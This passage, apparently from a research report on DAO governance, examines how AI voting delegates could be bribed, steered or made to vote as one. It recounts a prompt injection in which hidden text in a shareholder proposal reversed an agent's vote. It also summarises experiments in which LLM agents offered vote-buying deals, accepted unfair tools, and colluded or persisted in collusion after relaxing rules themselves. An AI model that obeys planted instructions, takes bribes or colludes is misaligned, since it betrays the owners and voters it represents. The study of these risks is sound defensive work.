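A DAO could try to make bribes less attractive by paying delegates itself. Cardano, a blockchain whose holders can delegate their votes, doesn't pay delegates directly. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) suggests that they serve for influence, reputation or the benefit to their other business, and warns that capable people may not be able to afford unpaid work. Delegates face no penalty for a bad vote, though holders who are paying attention can complain or move their votes elsewhere. House of Stake also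 prefers unpaid delegates, on the principle that people should vote because the decisions matter to them.

Beccuti and Schneider, who work at the Cardano Foundation, modelled how pay would affect delegates. The delegates in their model don't know whether a proposal is good, but working harder improves their chance of judging it correctly and attracts more delegated votes. They care only about their pay and how much effort the work takes.

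The simplest rule for paying delegates divides a fixed budget among them in proportion to their voting power. This rewards effort, but a delegate earns the same however she votes. She has no reason to vote either honestly or dishonestly, so in this model a one-cent bribe would be enough to sway her. Real delegates also have reputations to protect, which the model leaves out.

The alternative pays only delegates on the winning side, and only if that side includes more than half of all delegates. If the others are well informed and honest, a delegate's honest opinion is her best guess at which side will win. In one of Beccuti and Schneider's examples, three equally powerful delegates consider a proposal that is equally likely to be good or bad. This rule can lead them to work harder than proportional sharing would, which raises the chance of a correct decision from 86% to 91%.

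In the same example, suppose the budget is $1,200, so each delegate expects $400 if all three vote honestly. At the higher level of effort, each judges correctly about 82% of the time. A delegate who votes against her own judgement while the other two stay honest expects only about $239, so Victor has to offer at least $161 to bribe her.

But the rule also rewards collusion. If two of the three agree beforehand to vote no whatever the evidence, they always win. They split the $1,200 two ways when the third votes yes and three ways when she votes no, so each gets $500 on average, while she gets $200. The two colluders earn more than they would by voting honestly, even without a bribe from Victor.

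All three voting yes regardless of the evidence is also stable, because a lone dissenter would get nothing. Beccuti and Schneider acknowledge that such dishonest outcomes can exist alongside the honest one and that their rule doesn't determine which will occur. Victor would therefore gain a lot by convincing delegates that the others will vote his way. The P + epsilon attack also exploits rewards for joining the majority.

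In the model, a fixed budget buys less effort per delegate as the group grows. At the same costs, the same budget split among 21 equally hard-working delegates instead of three could pay for each to be right at most about 56% of the time. AI agents could ease this problem by reading proposals more cheaply. But an agent's pay goes to its owner or operator, so the pay affects the vote only through the instructions they give. If they tell the agent to earn as many rewards as possible, it should try to predict the majority rather than judge the proposal.

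Counting delegates is also risky when one operator can create many agents. Beccuti and Schneider describe someone with 60% of the voting power in a group of three, who can't collect the reward with only their own vote. If that person splits into three identities, those identities become a majority of the five members and still hold 60% of the voting power. They suggest starting with a fixed group and checking whether anyone controls more than one member. For AI delegates, that would mean finding out who runs each agent, since one operator could be behind several wallets and owners' names.

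## Hall's proxy-voting agent: can an AI delegate be bought or steered?

The political scientist Andy Hall tried to mislead his own AI voting agent, which the DAO-AI researchers never did with theirs. He used company votes rather than DAO votes. Shareholders vote on directors, executive pay and proposals from other shareholders. Most vote by proxy instead of attending the meeting, and asset managers often follow a specialist adviser. Two advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, have more than 90% of the market. Hall had been interested in AI delegates for years, and he built his agent after reports that JPMorgan was replacing such advisers with an AI system that would vote on $7 trillion of client assets.

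### Two agents and two reversals

In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, Hall describes building a personal agent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. He worked with the model to write down his views on how companies should be run, including a preference for transparency and a distrust of concentrated power. Then he gave it a proposal asking Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The agent recommended voting no, for reasons Hall recognised as his own.

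Hall then hid a short passage in the proposal where a human reader wouldn't see it. It contained made-up claims that large investors and both advisers backed the proposal, and an instruction for AI advisers to vote yes. The agent changed its recommendation to yes. Hall says advanced models now often notice hidden text and object to it, though not always.

His second agent used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions based on ISS's voting principles. It agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 real proposals, but small wording changes in its instructions noticeably changed that rate. Hall found this agent harder to sway than a model without the ISS instructions. He still reversed its advice on a proposal that Disney publish figures on its diversity programmes. This time he added a visible section to the proposal, presented as guidance for evaluating it, which claimed that major asset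 managers supported such ideas. Hall concedes that the section would look out of place in a real proposal.

Hall describes one reversal for each agent and doesn't say how many attempts failed, so these two demonstrations don't show how often such attempts succeed. Newer models might do better. Hall discloses consulting income from a16z crypto, which invests in blockchain companies, and from Meta, which develops AI models. Neither company has an obvious interest in showing that AI delegates are easy to fool.

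The 90% figure also warrants caution because it comes from only 35 proposals. Lee and Souther (2026), in *Beyond Bias*, also gave a model ISS's guidelines, and it matched ISS on 79% of proposals. They found that mismatches were more likely at companies that disclosed hiring a governance consultant, which was often ISS itself. Some mismatches may reflect a conflict of interest at ISS, and an agent trained to copy ISS perfectly would reproduce any resulting bias.

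Larger experiments support Hall's finding that models give weight to claims they can't check. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to grade incorrect solutions to maths problems, and added persuasive sentences irrelevant to the maths. All 14 models were susceptible to these additions. In the main results for four models and six sets of problems, a claim that an expert had checked the solution raised the average score in 18 of 24 cases. A claim that most people agreed with the solution, which is closer to what Hall used, raised it in only 11.

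The increases were usually just a few per cent. But a vote has only two or three possible outcomes, so a small push can reverse a close judgement. Hall chose controversial proposals, where this was most likely to happen.

### How steering differs from bribery

Hall steered his agents without bribing them or anyone else. If Victor steers Maria's agent in the same way, she has no payment to trace and no accomplice to question. Its written reason may sound like her own opinion, so she may never know that someone steered the agent.

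Steering can also be cheaper than bribery, because one misleading proposal reaches every agent that reads it. According to *Toward Web 4.0*, no DAO caps the share of voting power that AI agents may hold, so the rules don't limit the damage. But Victor can't be sure the proposal will mislead every agent, and its text stays public.

The line between steering and honest persuasion isn't always clear. Kekst CNC's *AI as the New Proxy Advisor* studied contested board elections and found that AI models favoured activist investors more than the two main advisers had. It advises companies to counter this by setting out a clear strategy. A board that does so is writing partly for AI models, but it isn't deceiving anyone. Other ways of steering an agent don't require false statements. Cherep et al. (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, tested how agents' choices respond to defaults, suggestions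 and highlighted information.

To defend an agent, Hall recommends instructing it to focus on what a proposal requires and discount claims about who supports it. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (2026) suggests that this kind of change can help. It tested models that read sales conversations and judged whether a deal was acceptable. In 31 cases the conversation included a false assurance, and the model caught only two through its own reasoning. When the researchers changed the checking task, it caught 28. Warning a model may do less, since Hwang and colleagues found that prompts designed to counter persuasion removed only part of its effect.

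Hall also advises people to treat an AI delegate as one adviser among several. *Building a Policy-First System for Proxy Voting and Governance Analysis*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that two organisations took a similar approach in 2026, testing an AI voting system by running it alongside their existing process. That is practical for a large investor, but a DAO member who uses an agent because she has no time to read proposals is unlikely to check its work.

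### Offers of votes, favours and money

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) lists vote manipulation among the concerns about agents in DAOs, but no published experiment appears to have offered an AI delegate a bribe for a DAO vote. The closest tests use games, company decisions and simulated committees.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to vote buying. The researchers put five AI agents in a group and told each to maximise its own earnings. In every round, each agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pool, which grew by 60% before the agents divided it equally. Every five rounds, the agents elected a manager, who could reward or punish the others. Candidates could send voters private offers before the ballot.

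The researchers then paid the manager five extra tokens a round, which gave candidates more reason to buy votes. The table shows how many private offers each model made per 100 agent-rounds, where one agent-round is one agent's turn in one round. Each group consisted of copies of one model.

| Model | Offers without a salary | Offers with a salary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
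| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

When being manager cost three tokens a round instead, the agents made fewer offers, so the incentive seems to matter. But the numbers are small. Each result comes from five games of 20 rounds, so Grok's 1.4 represents about seven messages. The researchers don't report how much the results varied between games.

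Some of the "offers" were also mild. In one example, a Claude agent promised to reward those who cooperated and asked for the other agent's vote, which is close to an ordinary campaign promise. Others proposed matching contributions and didn't mention votes. The researchers used software to sort the messages and hadn't yet checked its categories against human judgement.

The study shows which models make offers, but it doesn't give the share of voters who accepted them. Only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace from start to finish were kept. Voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%. This should not reassure a DAO much, because nothing in the game enforced a deal, whereas a smart contract could hold the payment until the agent had voted as agreed.

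*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) does report acceptance rates, though for an unfair advantage rather than a payment. Researchers offered competing agents two secret tools that would help them at others' expense. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused when the offer described the tools as unfair. When the offer described them neutrally, Qwen accepted the first tool 58% of the time and the second 90%, while Claude accepted the first 100% of the time and the second 49%.

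As a control, the researchers offered harmless tools in the same neutral wording, and the two models accepted those only 0% to 37% of the time, so they weren't just accepting everything. An explicit ethical warning cut acceptance of the secret tools to between 0% and 16% in the larger models, but three smaller ones still accepted them at least 55% of the time. Victor would be unlikely to include such a warning, and he could call his bribe a participation reward.

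Few researchers have offered money to the model itself. In *Making deals with AIs*, Finlinson and West (2025) promised models a share of $100 for reporting evidence of their own misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that differed from what their developers intended. They asked each model five times. Only two models, both from Google, claimed the reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for its share to go to AI safety research, and Gemini 2.0 Flash asked for tests of its own biases. The researchers carried out both requests.

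The other models may have refused because they had nothing to report, so the result doesn't show that they were indifferent to money. In trial runs, the researchers also told models that they wouldn't really be paid but should behave as if they would. The answers were similar, so it's hard to say whether the payment had any influence.

### When someone else gets the money

Victor may find it easier to pay the person an agent answers to. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) tested whether such a payment could affect an agent that nobody had asked to do anything improper. They gave eight models the accounts of a fictional company and asked how much of an investment to cut. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if annual profit reached a target, and in half of the trials the company was just short of it. Some models reported to the chief executive, and others to the board or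 an outside auditor. All had instructions to be objective.

The researchers ran 5,757 trials. In those where a cut would raise the profit figure, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget when the bonus was at stake. Those that reported to the auditor recommended cutting an extra 4.3%. Some response is reasonable for a company about to miss a target, so the difference of 3.8 points is the better measure of bias. That difference falls slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but the difference between the chief executive group and the board and auditor groups combined meets it.

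Two further comparisons strengthen the result. The bonus had no detectable effect on an equipment decision that wouldn't have changed the profit figure. In a follow-up with four models, the response was about three times as large when the bonus went to the agent's supervisor as when it went to another executive. But only five of the original eight models responded clearly. OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku did not.

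By analogy, a company that runs AI delegates might be able to profit from a vote without changing the delegates' instructions. If the delegates could read that the company would gain from one outcome, some might favor that outcome without being told to. This is a guess, because the study tested business recommendations, not votes.

An agent can also promise favours that its owner would have to carry out. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents negotiated over work on behalf of employees, and some promised that their employee would do a colleague a favour in return for a concession. A voting agent might similarly trade Maria's support on a later proposal without asking her.

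### What the tests suggest about DAO votes

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) provides some evidence on how well an agent might follow an instruction to ignore side payments. In one test, six models sorted a product manager's email. The system prompt (a model's standing instructions) warned that messages on a certain topic would count against the model's performance. When the prompt added that the topic must never affect how a message was handled, five models largely obeyed, but Llama 3.3 70B still failed to pass on about a fifth of the messages it should have.

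The same study found that a reward mentioned in a prompt usually had little effect, while one built into the rules of the task had more. In a bargaining game, five of the six models almost stopped lying when the penalty for a lie exceeded any possible gain. In a simulated committee, an agent's private ratings of candidates became more biased as its incentive to help one of them grew, though the line-up of candidates mattered more. The study tested these incentives in different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a bribery contract that pays automatically is closer to a built-in reward than to a promise in a prompt.

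A DAO probably can't solve the problem by choosing a model with a good general record. Zaman and colleagues ranked the six models by how much they manipulated others in each task, and found almost no relation between the rankings for different tasks. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, S P and Kumaraguru (2026) simulated governments staffed by AI agents and had another model look for corruption. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents abused their power or traded favours in 60% of runs under one form of government and in none under another. The simulations were highly simplified, but they suggest that an agent's surroundings can matter as much as the model.

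The tests don't show that an AI delegate would refuse a bribe, and they can't be used to estimate how often it would accept one. A direct experiment would give agents the same DAO proposal with and without a payment. It would vary who received the money and whether a contract guaranteed it, and include a payment unrelated to the vote as a control.

### An auditable delegate as a receipt

Proof of what her agent runs would help protect Maria against a dishonest operator, but it could also help her sell her vote. No published source seems to make this argument, which is an inference from how remote attestation and receipt-freeness work. It has four premises:

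1. An owner wants proof of which model and instructions her agent uses, because the operator could change either.
2. Proof that convinces her will also convince a briber. An ordinary attestation carries a signature, which Victor can check as easily as she can.
3. Someone who knows the model, the instructions and everything the agent will read can predict its vote, if necessary by running a copy.
4. The DAO counts the agent's vote, and the owner can't secretly replace it.

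If all four hold, Maria can tell her agent to vote yes, show Victor the proof and collect her $20. This works even if the DAO keeps ballots secret, because the agent provides the receipt. A DAO could therefore adopt a receipt-free voting system and lose the benefit when its members start using auditable agents.

This would change little at most DAOs today, because Victor can already see every vote, but it would matter at a DAO that adopted secret ballots. The simplest case doesn't need a TEE. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes agents on the UOMI Network that vote for token holders according to rules set in advance on the blockchain. If Victor can read a rule and the proposal, he may be able to work out the vote himself.

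Keeping the instructions private weakens the third premise. Strangers then have a harder time predicting Maria's vote or steering her agent with a tailored proposal. But she can still sell her vote if the attestation includes a fingerprint of her instructions, because she can show Victor the text that matches it.

A better design would leave Maria's instructions out of the attestation. The TEE would prove only that it was running a program that followed whatever its owner had entered. Maria would know what she had entered, but she could tell Victor anything. As in a voting booth, she could trust the equipment without being able to prove how she used it. Victor could still ask to watch her type the instructions or demand her password, so she would also need a way to change the instructions later without his knowledge.

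Randomness does little to prevent vote buying. A language model may give different answers to the same question, but it will almost always vote yes if instructed to do so whatever the proposal says. The program could instead reverse a random tenth of all votes. A yes from Maria would then count, on average, as 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of a vote. Victor would pay about a fifth less for it, but every honest owner would also lose a fifth of her influence.

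Last-minute changes are more promising. Maria could show Victor a yes instruction on Monday and switch to no just before the agent votes on Friday. Victor could respond by paying only for an attestation made when the agent votes, or by asking for a log of every change. Maria may want the same log to check that the operator hasn't interfered. Victor could also insist that she use software that locks her instructions until voting closes, much as the dark DAO prototype locks the right to vote.

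The remaining option is a proof that convinces only the owner. Cryptographers can build a proof that either a statement is true or someone forged the proof with Maria's private key. Maria knows she didn't forge it, but Victor can't be sure, so he can't rely on it as a receipt. The TEE would have to give her this proof instead of an ordinary attestation. The method fails if Maria's key is in an encumbered wallet that can't produce forgeries, because Victor would then know the proof was real.

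These defences suit a personal agent better than a delegate that votes for hundreds of people. Members of a group need to see how their delegate votes, and probably what instructions it follows, to judge whether it represents them. Showing the proof only to members wouldn't keep it from Victor, who could become a member by buying a few tokens.

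## Price-setting experiments and shared models: how AI voters could act as one

A single AI delegate rarely decides a vote unless it carries a large share of the tokens, but several delegates that vote together can decide many votes. They might vote together because they agreed to, because they learned from experience that cooperating benefits them, or because they run on the same model and separately reach the same conclusion. Votes that match only because of a shared model aren't collusion, but they can still let whoever controls or misleads that model decide the result.

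### Agreements between agents

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested whether agents that have started to collude will stop. In each round, two agents each check a small program for bugs and send the other a summary of their findings. Each then accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has received the complete log of the other's checks. The log never fits in the messages, so an agent that obeys the rules must always reject. But agents earn 10 points each time they accept correct work or reject incorrect work, so accepting usually earns more points. Cahyono counted a round as collusive if both agents accepted.

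The experiment used GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Cahyono saved 15 pairs of each model at the point where both agents had accepted for the second time. In nine of the 45 pairs, the agents had openly agreed to accept each other's summaries. In the other 36, collusion began when an agent relaxed the rule on its own.

Cahyono then stopped the reward and told the agents it had ended. They still colluded in 56% of rounds with GPT-6-Luna, 100% with DeepSeek and 97% with Gemini. Pairs that had made an explicit agreement were no quicker to stop colluding. Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded.

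Replacing one agent only partly stopped the collusion. When the reward was stopped, the newcomer always rejected, but its experienced partner still accepted in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts. When the reward continued, the pair often colluded again. GPT-6-Luna pairs did so within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Gemini pairs did so in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15. New DeepSeek pairs colluded so quickly that an experienced partner made no difference.

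A 10-point penalty with a message naming the violation cut collusion to 19% in GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82% in DeepSeek and 86% in Gemini. Two other remedies worked much better. Once the reward had stopped, erasing both agents' memories ended collusion in every pair. When the agents could send complete logs, they accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

"Collusion" is a strong word for agents coping with a rule that nobody could follow, and Cahyono calls their initial behaviour a reasonable adaptation. For a DAO, it matters more that the behaviour persisted. If delegates got into the habit of approving one another's grants, removing the benefit or replacing one of them might not stop it.

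The incentive that started the collusion is weaker in an ordinary DAO vote, because delegates don't usually earn more by approving each other's work. They might if they sit on a committee whose members apply to it for money, or if a pay rule rewards joining the majority, as in Beccuti and Schneider's model. Even then, not every deal would last. Agents in Seyedin and colleagues' election game broke most of their traceable deals, which often required one side to give something up after it had already got what it wanted. In Cahyono's game, by contrast, both agents gained from accepting in every round.

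Private communication can make the problem worse. *Colosseum* (2026) reports that a secret channel between two agents on a team changed how much they favoured each other, even though nobody had told them to collude.

### Cooperation without messages

Agents can also learn to cooperate by watching what others do. In the best-known experiment on this with language models, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) simulated a market in which two firms sell similar products. A separate GPT-4 agent set each firm's price in each of 300 periods. After each period, each agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. The agents could leave notes for themselves but couldn't send messages, and they weren't told that the rival was also a program. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation.

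The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that profit came first, and the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales volume. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, which is the price at which neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing its own price. Prices were higher with the version that stressed profit, and the two firms together earned almost as much as a monopolist who owned both would have.

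In this market the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Agents whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged 1.69 on average over the last 50 periods. When the researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the instructions that stressed profit, the average was 1.79, so the result doesn't depend on an old model.

The agents behaved as if they were rewarding and punishing each other. When one cut its price, the other tended to cut too and keep its price down for several periods. They also tended to follow each other's price increases. Many of their notes warned against starting a price war. To test whether these notes affected prices, the researchers rewound the runs to an earlier period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

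DAO delegates meet some of the conditions for this kind of cooperation. In most DAOs they can see how every address voted, and many of them meet again in later votes. Small changes in the wording of an agent's instructions probably matter here too, so an owner could unintentionally push her agent to cooperate with others.

DAO voting lacks other features of the market. A firm that cuts its price earns more immediately, and its rival can retaliate in the next period. A delegate usually gains nothing from a vote, and an agent instructed to promote the DAO's growth has no profit of its own to protect. Proposals also differ, so delegates have no single number, such as a price, to keep high together. The closest match is a recurring decision, such as Curve's regular division of new tokens or a quarterly round of grants. Two agents whose owners both want money could learn to support each other's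 requests and vote against anyone who breaks the pattern. No published experiment appears to have tested this.

The number of participants may also matter. Cahyono cites work by Keppo and colleagues in which adding sellers reduced collusion between language models, though not steadily. DAOs have many more than two voters, but a few large ones often decide the result, so a handful of agents could do so by cooperating.

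Fish and colleagues also tested auctions, which bear more directly on vote markets. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same to both, and the higher bidder paid its own bid. Competition should push both bids up to the item's full value. Bids came roughly that high when the researchers told the agents that higher bids win more often. When they instead told the agents that lower bids leave more profit, the agents often bid well below the item's value. Each agent earned 11.5% of that value on average, so together they kept about 23% that would otherwise have gone to the seller. LobbyFi also auctions blocs of votes, though under different rules. If AI agents bid against one another there, they might hold prices down too, and token owners would receive less for votes that did just as much damage.

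Agents can sometimes coordinate without repeated rounds because one option stands out and each agent can expect the others to choose it. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions in which players succeed by giving the same answer as a partner they can't talk to. The models often did as well as people or better, and models from the same family matched more often. But people clearly outperformed the models on one of the two sets of questions, where success depended more on shared culture. Extra reasoning didn't help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often produced a long argument and then picked the first answer in a shuffled list.

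The same researchers tried a bargaining game in which two players divide discs on a board. Without communicating, each player chooses who should get each disc. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. Playing against recorded human choices, GPT-oss-120B earned 28.5 points on average, while the humans earned 32.0. A smaller version of the model earned the same, but its human partners earned only 18.8. The larger model was therefore better at finding a division that suited both sides.

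Agents have little to coordinate in this way on a yes-or-no proposal, but much more in an election like Arbitrum's, with a dozen candidates for three seats. Agents that wanted to concentrate their votes might all choose the first name on the list without discussing it. The DAO could make that harder by showing each voter the names in a different order.

### Different models, same mistakes

Agents may vote alike even if each ignores the others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 71 models gave to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among each question's three wrong answers would have produced a match 33% of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and harder questions, the match rate was 42%, compared with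 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company shared more of their errors, as did models built on the same base design. Accurate models also tended to share errors, even when they came from different companies. A DAO that moves to more accurate models should therefore expect fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are more likely to affect several delegates at once.

Kim and colleagues also simulated how this could affect people judged by the models. Twenty employers each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants independently and at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Similarly, 20 AI delegates in a DAO might all reject a grant applicant for the same reason.

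Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the overlap as a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. Every vote counts fully if *φ* is 0, meaning the errors are unrelated, but all the models together are worth one vote if it is 1. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth fewer than 2.6. Human annotators were worth 5.8 votes by the same measure.

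The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely above the best single model's 71.8%. A majority vote among independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

Models may make the same errors simply because some questions are hard for all of them. To test this, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty accounts for only a small part of the overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found similar results in a subject closer to governance. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it.

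Answers from copies of one model overlap even more. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measured correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 among repeated answers from the same model. 100 delegates running on one model would count as 1.9 independent votes at the lowest correlation and 1.03 at the highest.

The choice of models can affect how often delegates make the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) looked at cases in which at least one of two models was wrong. One pair gave the same wrong answer in 46.5% of those cases, and another in only 2.1%. A DAO could look for delegates whose models rarely give the same wrong answer, but it would need to test them on proposals, since results on exam questions may not carry over.

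All these studies used questions or judgements that researchers could score against some standard. Many DAO votes depend instead on what members want, and on those votes agents can differ because their owners gave them different instructions. Event Horizon's agents share one model, and their pool still split on council pay, although owners may have cast some of those votes themselves. Shared errors are more dangerous when a vote depends on a fact, such as whether a routine-looking proposal contains an instruction to empty the treasury.

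### Voting-bloc entropy

A DAO with 1,000 delegates may look well protected against capture, but the number means little if most of them always vote together. Fábrega and colleagues proposed a measure, voting-bloc entropy, that treats voters with closely aligned interests as one bloc. Several formulas would fit their definition. The simplest uses "min-entropy", which depends only on the largest bloc:

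voting-bloc entropy = −log₂(largest bloc's share of all tokens)

Suppose 100 delegates each hold 1% of the voting power and vote independently. The largest bloc is a single delegate, so the score is −log₂(0.01) = 6.64 bits. If 60 of them always vote alike, the largest bloc holds 60% and the score falls to −log₂(0.60) = 0.74 bits. A measure based only on who holds the tokens would stay at 6.64. The score drops by one bit each time the largest bloc doubles, and a score below 1 means one bloc holds a majority.

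A large holder can't raise the score by spreading tokens over many addresses, because those addresses all serve her interests and stay in one bloc. Nor can an operator raise it by creating many AI delegates under different names, as long as the analysis groups them correctly.

One of the paper's two results on bribery is a theorem that successful bribery lowers the score, because bribed voters join the briber's bloc. This is true when the new bloc is larger than any that existed before, but not always. Suppose 60% of tokens oppose a proposal and 40% favour it, and Victor bribes opponents holding 11% of all tokens to switch sides. The bribe reverses the result, but the largest bloc shrinks from 60% to 51% and the score rises from 0.74 to 0.97.

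The other result is that as the score rises, a briber has to buy more tokens or corrupt more voters to guarantee an outcome. This formalises Austgen and colleagues' point about which DAOs a dark DAO threatens most. Fábrega and colleagues conclude that designers should expect large-scale bribery to become a greater risk as DAOs decentralise.

The score also doesn't show why a bloc votes alike. It is 0.74 whether the 60 delegates belong to separate owners, whom a briber would have to pay one by one, or to a single operator.

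The researchers calculated the score for 34 DAOs, using past votes to estimate people's interests because they couldn't observe those directly. Software sorted the members of each DAO into three groups by how they had voted on ten proposals at a time. The table gives the average scores for seven DAOs and the size of the largest bloc that each score implies.

| DAO | Average score | Implied share of largest bloc |
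|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 0.99 | 50% |
| Arbitrum | 0.93 | 53% |
| Nouns DAO | 0.88 | 54% |
| Gitcoin | 0.85 | 55% |
| Uniswap | 0.74 | 60% |
| Decentraland | 0.60 | 66% |
| Aave | 0.54 | 69% |

The shares are approximate because they come from averages, and the scores varied a good deal over time. The shares also don't mean that a cartel controls each DAO. With only three groups, the largest must hold at least a third of the tokens, so no DAO could have scored above 1.58. Members who don't vote also count as a bloc, which the researchers call the "inactivity whale", and it may be the largest bloc in a DAO with low turnout. The researchers also caution against using the scores to compare DAOs directly.

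This measure counts inactive holders as a single bloc, the "inactivity whale," which makes it hard to use for judging AI delegation. Fábrega and colleagues prove that the score can't fall when inactive holders delegate, as long as no delegate's bloc becomes larger than the inactive one was. The score usually rises, because the idle tokens end up with several people who vote differently. But if the holders of an idle 60% of tokens all appoint AI agents that vote alike, the score stays at 0.74 even though their bloc now decides every vote.

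### Telling collusion from correlation

Honest agreement also lowers the score. Uniswap members take a preliminary vote, which helps them discuss and improve a proposal, then a binding one. The average score fell from 0.78 in the preliminary votes to 0.66 in the binding ones. This suggests that the measure responds to agreement as its designers intended, but the discussion was meant to produce agreement.

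Delegates also vote alike because most proposals are uncontroversial. Suppose two delegates each vote with the winning side 94% of the time, for unrelated reasons. If there are only two options, they will match in 0.94² + 0.06², or 88.7%, of votes, so 89% agreement between them would be unremarkable.

Close votes are more informative. An investigator could adapt Kohli's shuffling test by grouping proposals that were about equally contested and shuffling each delegate's votes within each group. If two delegates match much more often in the real record than in the shuffled ones, something probably links their votes. The link could be a secret deal, a shared model, the same news source or similar instructions from their owners. Votes show what a delegate chose but not how it reached that choice. In *The On-Chain and Off-Chain Mechanisms of DAO-to-DAO Voting*, Lloyd, Ó Broin and Harrigan (2026)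 note the same limit for DAOs that vote in other DAOs.

Payments are stronger evidence, especially if they arrive only after votes for a particular side or come from someone who gained from the result. A regular salary from the same source is much weaker evidence. Bribers can hide payments, as the dark DAO prototype showed, so finding none doesn't rule out bribery.

Messages can reveal an agreement directly, if investigators can get them. Public discussion alone may not reveal one. In the simulated committees in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026), colluding agents often gave no public sign of their aim before the vote. Agents that have learned to cooperate by watching one another, like the price-setting agents, may never have exchanged a message.

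AI delegates allow a test that nobody can perform on people. If the operator has saved everything an agent received before a vote, investigators can run that vote again with one thing changed. Fish and colleagues used this method when they replaced their agents' notes, and Cahyono used it to compare the same pair of agents under different conditions. For two delegates that keep voting alike, three changes would be useful:

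| Change in the rerun | If the votes still match | If they stop matching |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the other delegate's messages and votes | They may decide separately, or remember an earlier arrangement | At least one responds to the other |
| Also erase their memories of past votes | A shared model, data or instructions is more likely | Something in their history links them |
| Give one of them a different model | Shared data or instructions is more likely | The shared model probably caused the match |

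Hiding the agents' messages without erasing their memories could mislead investigators. Cahyono's experienced agents mostly kept accepting after losing their partners, so behaviour that began as collusion can look independent. Language models also vary from run to run, so investigators would have to repeat each test many times.

A delegate that changes its vote when it can't see another delegate's messages isn't necessarily colluding. It may have found a good argument in those messages, or it may trust the other delegate's expertise. To show collusion, investigators would also need evidence that the two were acting on an understanding, and that this understanding worked against their owners or the other voters. Two delegates that repeatedly approve each other's weak grant applications, but reject similar ones from strangers, would be much harder to excuse.

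The reruns depend on the operator, who would have to keep complete records and hand them over unaltered. Remote attestation could help show that the records are genuine. The DAO shouldn't simply publish them, though, because vote sellers could use them as receipts.

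## MACI: a voting system that makes proof of a vote worthless

In 2019 Vitalik Buterin proposed Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI), a voting system meant to make vote receipts worthless as proof. A voter can show a briber a genuine, correctly signed vote, but the briber can't tell whether it counted.

### Earlier ways to deceive a briber

Tuinstra and Benaloh's receipt-free scheme of 1994 relies on a voting booth. There, the election authority gives the voter an encrypted yes and an encrypted no, and convinces her which is which through a series of questions and answers. She then casts one of them. She can lie to a briber about her vote because she has no way to prove it to him. She doesn't know the random numbers used to encrypt the ballots, and she could have invented a transcript of the questions and answers that showed either ballot to be the yes.

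Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson's scheme, first published in 2005, replaces the voting booth with fake credentials that voters can sell, but it needs a registrar to issue the real ones. A DAO has no booth and usually no registrar. MACI also uses credentials that secretly don't work. A voter can cancel her key during the vote, and an operator called the coordinator tracks which keys are valid.

### From registration to result

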